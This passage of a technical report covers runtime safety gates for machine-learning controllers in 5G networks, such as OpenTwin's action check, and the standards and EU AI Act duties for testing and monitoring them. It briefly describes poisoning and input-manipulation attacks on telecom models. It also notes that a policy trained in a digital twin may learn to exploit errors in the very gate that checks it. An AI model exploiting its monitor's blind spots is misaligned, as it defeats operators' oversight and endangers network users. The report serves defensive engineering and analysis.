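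The gate then puts a range around the prediction and admits the action only if the whole range lies in the safe region, the set of outcomes that the operator accepts. If the predicted load is 70 percent and the operator's cap is 80 percent, a radius of 10 percent of the prediction gives a range of 63 to 77 percent, and the gate admits the action. A radius of 20 percent gives a range of 56 to 84 percent, so the gate refuses it. When a prediction covers several KPMs, the radius applies to their weighted average error, so the error in one KPM can exceed the radius if the errors in the others are small enough.

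The radius depends on how good the recent predictions were. After every step, the gate compares the prediction with the measured outcome and updates the radius:

q(t+1) = max(0, q(t) + γ(err(t) − α))

Here *q* is the radius, α is the error budget and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The term err is 1 for a miss, when the outcome fell outside the range, and 0 for a hit, when it fell inside. With a radius of 10 percent, α = 0.1 and γ = 1, a miss raises the radius to 10.9 percent and a hit lowers it to 9.9 percent. Nine hits and one miss cancel out, so the radius settles where about one outcome in ten falls outside the range.

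If the predictions get worse, the range widens and the gate blocks more actions. The bound on wrong approvals therefore does not depend on the accuracy of the simple formula, although the energy saving does. Checking one action takes about 7.5 microseconds, well within an xApp's time limit.

### How the gate performed

The main tests ran an energy-saving xApp in simulation. The safe region capped each cell's load at 50 percent and required a signal-to-interference ratio above −12 decibels. Without the gate, the xApp left the safe region in 34.6 percent of steps under stable conditions and 11.1 percent under drift. With the gate, the rate of wrong approvals was at most a tenth of the budget, for every budget from 0.05 to 0.30. In the worst drift scenario at a budget of 0.05, the gate wrongly approved an action in 0.16 percent of steps.

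This safety greatly reduced the energy savings. Separate tests compared the gate with an ideal one that was given every outcome in advance. At a budget of 0.30, the loosest tested, OpenTwin's gate admitted 47 percent of the safe actions and kept about 40 percent of the ideal energy saving. About one in 13 of the actions it admitted was unsafe. The gate still admitted far more of the proposals from a safe policy (26.5 percent) than from a deliberately unsafe one (1.9 percent).

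The gate adapted slowly to changes in traffic. With a budget of 0.10, its range should contain the outcome in 90 percent of steps, but after the traffic drifted or became bursty, it did so in only about 85 percent. Each run lasted 27 to 35 steps, so the radius could grow by at most 1.75 percentage points, when it needed to grow by 3.5 to 9.6. Few unsafe approvals followed, because the gate had already refused the proposed action in at least 69.6 percent of the steps where its range missed the outcome. Still, the range is least reliable just after a change, when an operator most needs the gate.

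The researchers also connected OpenTwin to a complete open-source 5G system with a simulated radio channel. The twin ran on entirely different software, so the two could not share a programming error. In stable conditions, the twin's average error was between 0.2 and 4.9 percent, depending on the KPM. The range again contained the outcome in about 85 percent of steps, and the gate approved no unsafe actions. The setup had at most three phones, so it provides little evidence about crowded networks.

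In a test on radio hardware, a base station served a commercial 5G module through a cable whose signal loss the researchers could adjust. The operator required a speed of at least 30 megabits per second. The gate allowed additional losses of up to 30 decibels and blocked 35 and 40. When the researchers bypassed the gate, the speed fell below the minimum at 40 decibels but stayed just above it at 35. The gate had therefore blocked one safe action and allowed no unsafe ones, though the test covered only a few settings.

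### Commands that never take effect

A check on proposed actions assumes that the network carries out the actions the check admits. The fault in the E2 commands that report success without changing the scheduler affected every control handler of this kind in the version of the open-source base station that *OpenTwin* tested. The opposite error also occurred, because two versions of the E2 protocol encode an acknowledgment differently and a controller could read a successful command as a failure.

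For the cell-sleep model, the danger is that a base station acknowledges a wake command but does not carry it out. The management system then records the booster as awake while nearby phones have no signal. A sleep command that is not carried out does no direct harm, but it can make the gate's check unreliable, because the gate compares its prediction for a sleeping booster with measurements of one that is still awake.

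OpenTwin therefore confirms an action by checking what the scheduler does. The researchers verified that the scheduler on a second vendor's base station allocated exactly the share of capacity the xApp had requested. Connecting that equipment and the radio hardware exposed seven compatibility faults, some of which crashed the shared controller. Five of the seven could not appear in a single-vendor network.

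### What the error budget guarantees

The gate makes a wrong approval when the whole range is safe but the outcome is not. The outcome then lies outside the range, which is a miss, so wrong approvals cannot be more frequent than misses. The update rule keeps the average rate of misses near or below the budget in the long run, even if the network drifts unexpectedly. This result requires no assumptions about how the KPMs are distributed.

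Over *T* steps, the miss rate may exceed the budget by up to (*B* + γ)/(γ*T*), where *B* is the largest prediction error that the gate counts. If *B* is 100 percentage points and γ is 1, the possible excess falls to one percentage point after 10,100 steps. An xApp that acts every second completes those steps in under three hours, but an rApp that makes one decision an hour for one booster takes 14 months.

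The budget is also a share of all decision steps, including those in which the model proposes nothing unsafe. Over 100,000 steps, a budget of 5 percent permits 5,000 wrong approvals. If the model proposes an unsafe action in only 2 percent of steps, the gate could in principle approve all 2,000 unsafe actions and still meet the budget. In OpenTwin's drift tests, the unprotected xApp left the safe region in 11.1 percent of steps, so it would have met a budget of 20 or 30 percent without a gate. The measured results are therefore much better evidence that the gate works than the guarantee is.

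An operator would learn more from the share of unsafe proposals that the gate admits, but that share is hard to measure on a live network because refused actions are never carried out, so their effects can't be observed.

Wrong approvals can also cluster at the worst times. Five percent of the hours in a year is 438, enough to cover the busiest hour of every day. Such clustering is plausible because the update rule shrinks the radius after a long run of accurate predictions on quiet nights. If the radius has fallen to 2 percent, a predicted load of 78 percent gives a range of 76.4 to 79.6 percent, just under a cap of 80 percent, so the gate admits the action. If a crowd then pushes the load 10 percent above the prediction, it reaches almost 86 percent. Separate radii for quiet and busy hours would help, although each would take longer to adjust.

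Every miss counts the same, whether a cell exceeds its cap by one percentage point or an entire district loses service. An operator could set a much smaller budget for severe outcomes, but with *n* past predictions, the smallest budget the gate can certify at the start is 1/(*n* + 1). The longest test runs supplied 39 predictions, so the minimum was 2.5 percent. A budget of one in a million would require about a million predictions.

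The guarantee also depends on how the operator defines "safe". *OpenTwin* gives the example of a region where every *served* phone has an adequate signal and no cell is too full. A phone that loses coverage when a booster goes to sleep is no longer served, so its loss violates neither condition. The gate could therefore approve the action, record a correct prediction and stay within its budget. Limiting how many phones may disappear from the area after a sleep command would reveal at least the larger coverage holes.

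Blocking an action can be harmful too. If the gate blocks all of an xApp's proposals, OpenTwin leaves the network as it is. Suppose a coverage cell is at 95 percent load, the cap is 80 percent, and waking a booster would cut the load to a predicted 75 percent. With a radius of 10 percent, the predicted range extends to 82.5 percent, which is above the cap, so the gate blocks the wake command and the cell stays at 95 percent. For the cell-sleep model, the operator should exempt wake commands from the gate, or at least compare them with the predicted result of doing nothing.

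### A gate behind a sandbox

How much a gate adds to sandbox testing depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose a model would take 1,000 different unsafe actions. Sandbox tests find 950 of them, which the developers correct, leaving 50. If a gate misses 10 percent of unsafe actions, independently of the sandbox, it lets five of the 50 through. But suppose 40 of the 50 come from an error that the sandbox and the gate share, such as a radio map that wrongly shows the coverage cell reaching certain streets. The gate then misses all 40, plus one of the other ten.

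| | Shared model error | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions that the sandbox misses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Of these, actions that the gate also misses | 40 | 1 | 41 |

The gate stops nine of the 50 actions instead of 45. Testing the gate alone would not reveal this problem, because its miss rate over all 1,000 unsafe actions could still be 10 percent. Most of those actions are easy cases that the sandbox also catches. The operator needs the gate's miss rate for the actions that get past the sandbox. One way to estimate it is to use a more detailed simulator in place of the real network, put a known error into both the sandbox and the gate, and count the unsafe actions that pass both.

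OpenTwin's gate has some protection against shared errors, because its radius grows when live measurements differ from its predictions. This works for an error in cell load, which the network reports, but not for a coverage hole that appears in no KPM. The gate also overlaps with training, because the researchers trained a cell-sleep policy in the same twin before passing its proposals through the gate. They describe the gate as an independent safety layer, and it does evaluate the proposals separately. But if the gate's prediction formula contains an error that the policy learned to exploit in the twin, the policy may propose exactly the actions that the gate misjudges.

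The operator can reduce the overlap by basing the sandbox and the gate on different simulators and radio measurements. Fixed limits also help because they use no radio map. A maximum of two sleeping boosters per district would limit how many people the 41 remaining actions could cut off, although it would not stop the first of them.

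## What standards and law require before and after deployment

3GPP's management standard, TS 28.105, does not require operators to emulate a model before using it or to set limits such as never letting more than two boosters in a district sleep. Its requirements apply to the companies that build management systems. In the European Union, the AI Act could make testing and monitoring legally required from December 2027, but only for network models that count as safety components, and its text is open to interpretation about which ones do.

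TR 104 051, ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), surveys attacks on telecom models and possible defences. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists its mandatory security requirements.

| Safeguard | TS 28.105 | TR 104 051 | O-RAN Alliance's list | AI Act, high-risk systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on a data set | "shall" | Described | Not listed | "shall" test, method left open |
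| Emulation | "should"; the step is optional | A separate test bed "may be required" | Not listed | Not named |
| Performance monitoring | "shall" for outputs and evaluations | Strict monitoring of AI agents, without "shall" | Mandatory for security events only | "shall" |
| Deactivation | "should" | Absent | Not listed | "shall" offer a way to stop the system, where proportionate |
| Input protection | Absent for live inputs | Suggested | Mandatory | "shall", where appropriate |
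| Action checks | Absent, but "should" for limits on exploration | Absent | Not listed | Not named |
| Fallback | Described, with no requirement of its own | Absent | Not listed | "may" |

### What TS 28.105 obliges a vendor to build

The requirements in TS 28.105 describe what a management system can do on request. ETSI writes that the producer "shall" be able to accept an operator's request to test a particular model. A vendor that claims to follow the standard has to build this function, but the operator doesn't have to use it. The three requirements on emulation are worded the same way but use "should", so a vendor can leave emulation out.

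Under the clause on loading, a model that has met its performance criteria in testing, and "optionally" in emulation, could then be loaded into the inference function. Loading is the natural point for an operator to require a passed emulation, but some models skip the loading step. ETSI notes that deployment may be unnecessary if the training and inference functions are located together, such as in the same base station. An operator with such equipment would need another way to hold back a new version.

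Clause 6.5 contains 27 requirements for models in live use. Eleven use "shall", and all of these concern information, feedback or the operator's stated preferences. They let the operator obtain a model's outputs, its performance and the actions that followed from it. The other 16 use "should" and cover updates, deactivation, the inference history, explanations and tracing a deterioration to a particular model.

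No requirement specifically covers fallback. An operator can return to an earlier model through the loading function, which is mandatory ("shall"), but registering old versions for later retrieval is only recommended ("should"). Returning to control without machine learning depends on deactivation, which is also only recommended. A fully compliant product might therefore let an operator replace one model with another but not run the network without any model.

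Some sentences that sound like requirements are not binding. For example, the lifecycle description says that a model which fails testing or emulation "needs to be re-trained". 3GPP's list of binding words includes "shall" but not "needs to", so the sentence does not oblige anyone to retrain the model or keep it off the network.

The standard's data model marks each field as mandatory, conditional or optional. The record for a machine-learning model must include its version and the conditions it is expected to run in. Recording the conditions it actually runs in is optional, as is linking to the thresholds that trigger retraining. An operator that wants to compare expected and actual conditions automatically should check that the product fills in both fields.

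An operator can make any of these recommendations binding by writing it into a purchase contract. Besides changing "should" to "shall", the contract would have to set a deadline for deactivation and a pass mark for emulation, since the standard sets neither. Following the standard does not settle any legal question, and ETSI expressly declines to guarantee that its documents conform to any law.

### Later versions and Release 20

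The wording above comes from version 19.3.0, and the specification has since reached at least version 19.5.0. Under 3GPP's numbering rules, the middle number rises for substantive changes and the last for editorial ones, so versions 19.4.0 and 19.5.0 both contain technical changes or corrections. A buyer should therefore name the version in a contract. 3GPP's page for the specification, *Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2022), lists it as "under change control", meaning 3GPP has approved it and continues to revise it.

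Work on the next release, Release 20, had begun by mid-2025, when a presentation by Al-Kanani and Yao included plans for it. An early draft of a new 3GPP study, TR 28.882 (2025), has chapters on training, testing, emulation and deployment. The training chapter has headings for use cases, potential requirements, possible solutions and their evaluation, but the use cases are still placeholders.

The study cannot make emulation compulsory, because 3GPP does not allow "shall" in technical reports. 3GPP would first have to put any conclusion into a specification such as TS 28.105. Even then, a "shall" in the usual form would require vendors to offer emulation but would not require operators to use it.

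### Security requirements for telecom AI

TR 104 051 is also a technical report, and its list of modal verbs omits "shall". In it, ETSI (2025) writes that a separate test bed "may be required" for training and evaluating any new model because telecom systems are critical infrastructure. Models that learn offline are evaluated entirely in the test bed, while those that learn online are evaluated continuously both inside and outside it. During training and evaluation, models should have no connection to the systems that would act on their output. This condition is similar to the subscriber test for telling emulation from deployment.

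ETSI warns that a faulty or malicious AI agent in live use could be a powerful means of attack, and that operators need to monitor such agents strictly. It doesn't specify what to measure or how often.

Two of the attacks ETSI describes concern functions like those in the RAN. An attacker who slightly alters the inputs of a mobility model could cause handovers to worse cells and degrade service in a chosen area. A poisoned load-balancing model could overload particular cells when a trigger appears. For both, ETSI refers back to its advice on time-series models, which is to train them for robustness and combine several of them. It mentions energy saving as another use of machine learning in the RAN but does not analyse attacks on it, so a vendor of a cell-sleep model would have to identify the threats itself.

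A draft study by 3GPP (2022) named robustness against data poisoning as a key issue for machine learning in the RAN and included a heading for potential security requirements. The clause on live use in TS 28.105 has no requirement that would protect a model from false measurements.

The O-RAN Alliance goes furthest on inputs. It bases its security requirements on an analysis of more than 160 threats, including new threats to machine learning that it identified in 2024 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025). The 2026 list of requirements has 14 mandatory entries for AI. Some protect the model and the data through measures such as access control, secure sourcing and cleaning of data, and prevention of poisoning. Others name techniques, including adversarial training, distillation, model ensembles and differential privacy, which limits what an outsider can learn about any one person in the training data.

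Requiring a technique is weaker than requiring a result. A vendor could apply both adversarial training and distillation and still sell a model that fails under attack, since the attacks by Gajjar and colleagues overcame both. The entry "Robust AI/ML models" comes closer to requiring a result, but it can't be tested without a measurable threshold. A buyer could, for example, require that altering load reports by up to 5 percentage points change no more than one decision in 1,000.

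The list also has general requirements that help protect models. Vendors must sign their applications, the management system must validate the signatures, and each application may have only the access it needs. Equipment must log anomalous events and raise alarms for abnormal use of computing resources. These requirements would not reveal a cell-sleep model that has become worse at predicting demand, because such a model uses its normal amount of computing power and logs in correctly.

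These requirements bind vendors that claim to follow O-RAN's specifications, but operators that want proof of compliance need independent tests. The O-RAN ALLIANCE is setting up a security assurance programme with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, so that outside testers can certify equipment. The test specifications planned for 2026 cover the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management system, but the plan does not mention one for the near-real-time RIC, where xApps run.

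ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1 of the O-RAN Alliance's specification, which reached version 14.0 in February 2026. Buyers who cite only the ETSI document in a contract could miss five versions' worth of changes.

### Radio features whose model changes after approval

Phones face stricter rules than management software. Before a new phone goes on sale, a laboratory usually connects it to equipment that imitates a base station and checks that it meets 3GPP's minimum performance. This conformance test works well when the tested behaviour stays the same. But if a phone uses a neural network to predict the best radio beam, a software update may replace that model a month later, and the test result then applies to a model the phone no longer uses.

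3GPP's work plan for Release 19 listed validation after deployment, which is needed when a model changes or drifts, among the testing questions to study. It also listed how well a model generalises and whether tests should use simulated radio channels or field data.

Repeating the test for every update would be the simplest answer, but it could take a lot of laboratory time. If 200 types of phone each received a new model once a month, laboratories would run 2,400 extra tests a year. Repeated tests would also share a weakness with sandbox tests. Because the test conditions are public, a manufacturer could train its model on them and score well without doing equally well in everyday use.

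Monitoring a beam-selection model in service by occasionally measuring all the beams avoids both difficulties. A conformance test could then focus on whether the phone reports its measurements correctly and returns to ordinary beam selection on command. Those functions should change less often than the model, and they limit the harm from a bad update whatever the model has learned.

How the new model reaches the phone also affects who can control it. ETSI compares sending it over the network's control channels with sending it as ordinary data. Control channels give the operator full control and protect the model in transit, but a large model could crowd out the signalling that keeps phones connected. Ordinary data channels can carry large models, but with end-to-end encryption the operator cannot see what it is delivering. In ETSI's example, an outside company's model makes handovers slow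 or unreliable, and subscribers would blame the operator, which had no say in the update. ETSI also describes a hybrid in which control channels set up the encryption keys and ordinary data channels carry the model. This proves that the model arrived unaltered from an approved source, but not that anyone tested it.

### When a network model is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. For the meaning of that infrastructure, the Act's recitals refer to a list in an earlier EU directive. The list includes providers of public electronic communications networks, so mobile networks are in scope. It is much less certain whether a cell-sleep model counts as a safety component.

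Article 3 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A cell-sleep model seems to meet the second condition, since wrongly switching off a cell could stop someone from calling an ambulance.

Recital 55 supports the opposite conclusion. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are systems for monitoring water pressure and for controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A cell-sleep model does not fit this description because its purpose is to save electricity, not to protect infrastructure, people or property.

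Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but cannot override its articles, so neither reading is obviously wrong. The narrow reading seems closer to what legislators intended, because the broad one could cover almost any model that controls a network people use for emergency calls. A vendor that relies on the narrow reading takes a legal risk until a regulator or court decides which one applies.

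Under the narrow reading, a runtime check can, oddly, look more like a safety component than the model it supervises. For example, a learned action check meant to keep emergency calls available directly protects people, and the network can run without it. A detector used only to find falsified load reports would probably not count as a safety component, because the recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A fixed rule written entirely by engineers would not normally be an AI system.

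The Act may also exempt a model that only gives advice. It exempts some systems in the listed categories if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a preparatory task for a human assessment. A load forecast that an engineer reads before planning overnight operations might qualify. The case for exemption would be much weaker if the same forecast fed a script that switches off cells. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasoning.

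### Duties before a high-risk model enters service

Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An operator that buys a cell-sleep model is normally the deployer and has fewer duties, but an operator that builds a model for its own network is both provider and deployer.

The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test the system before it goes on sale or into use. The tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets beforehand. For the cell-sleep model, a provider might accept at most one harmful switch-off per 10,000 booster-nights. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 independent and representative booster-nights without a harmful switch-off to show with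 95 percent confidence that the model meets this limit.

The Act does not name emulation, but its duty to identify and test for risks would in practice push a provider towards an emulated network when a model's main danger lies in the effects of its actions. A recorded data set can't show those effects, so the provider would find it hard to argue that one is enough.

The design must also allow for runtime protection. A high-risk system must log events automatically and let people oversee it and, where proportionate, stop it in a safe state. It must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and the Act mentions backup plans as one way to make it robust. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned data and manipulated inputs. If a model keeps learning, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

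For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system. A system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. TS 28.105 is not a harmonised standard, so a vendor could meet every mandatory requirement in it and still have to prove compliance with the Act separately.

Trials on the live network raise a further difficulty because the Act allows real-world testing before a system is on the market only with safeguards such as an approved plan, a time limit and participants' informed consent. An operator could hardly get consent from everyone who might walk through a district where booster cells are in sleep mode. A staged rollout that doesn't meet these conditions would probably count as putting the system into service, and the provider would have to fulfil the duties above before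 the system puts any cell into sleep mode.

### Duties after deployment

The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This is the closest any of these documents comes to requiring that a dangerous model be switched off.

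Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a high-risk model caused an outage like AT&T's, the two-day limit might not apply, because engineers eventually restored service. A death or serious injury resulting from the outage would still be reportable, but a coverage hole that harmed nobody probably would not be.

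Operators that build their own models may have even less to report under the Act. The Act narrows its reporting duty for providers already subject to equivalent duties under other EU laws, and the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires operators to report significant incidents whether or not machine learning contributed. NIS2 also requires operators to manage risks to their networks, but it has no specific rule on testing models in a sandbox.

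An update that substantially modifies a system requires a new assessment of compliance. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and covered them in the first assessment. A provider could, for example, document the limits within which a cell-sleep model may adjust itself and test the worst behaviour those limits allow.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the category that includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

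The 2024 text also exempts most systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An operator that installs a cell-sleep model before December 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, even if the broad reading prevails. The Act does not directly address whether routine retraining changes the design of such a model.
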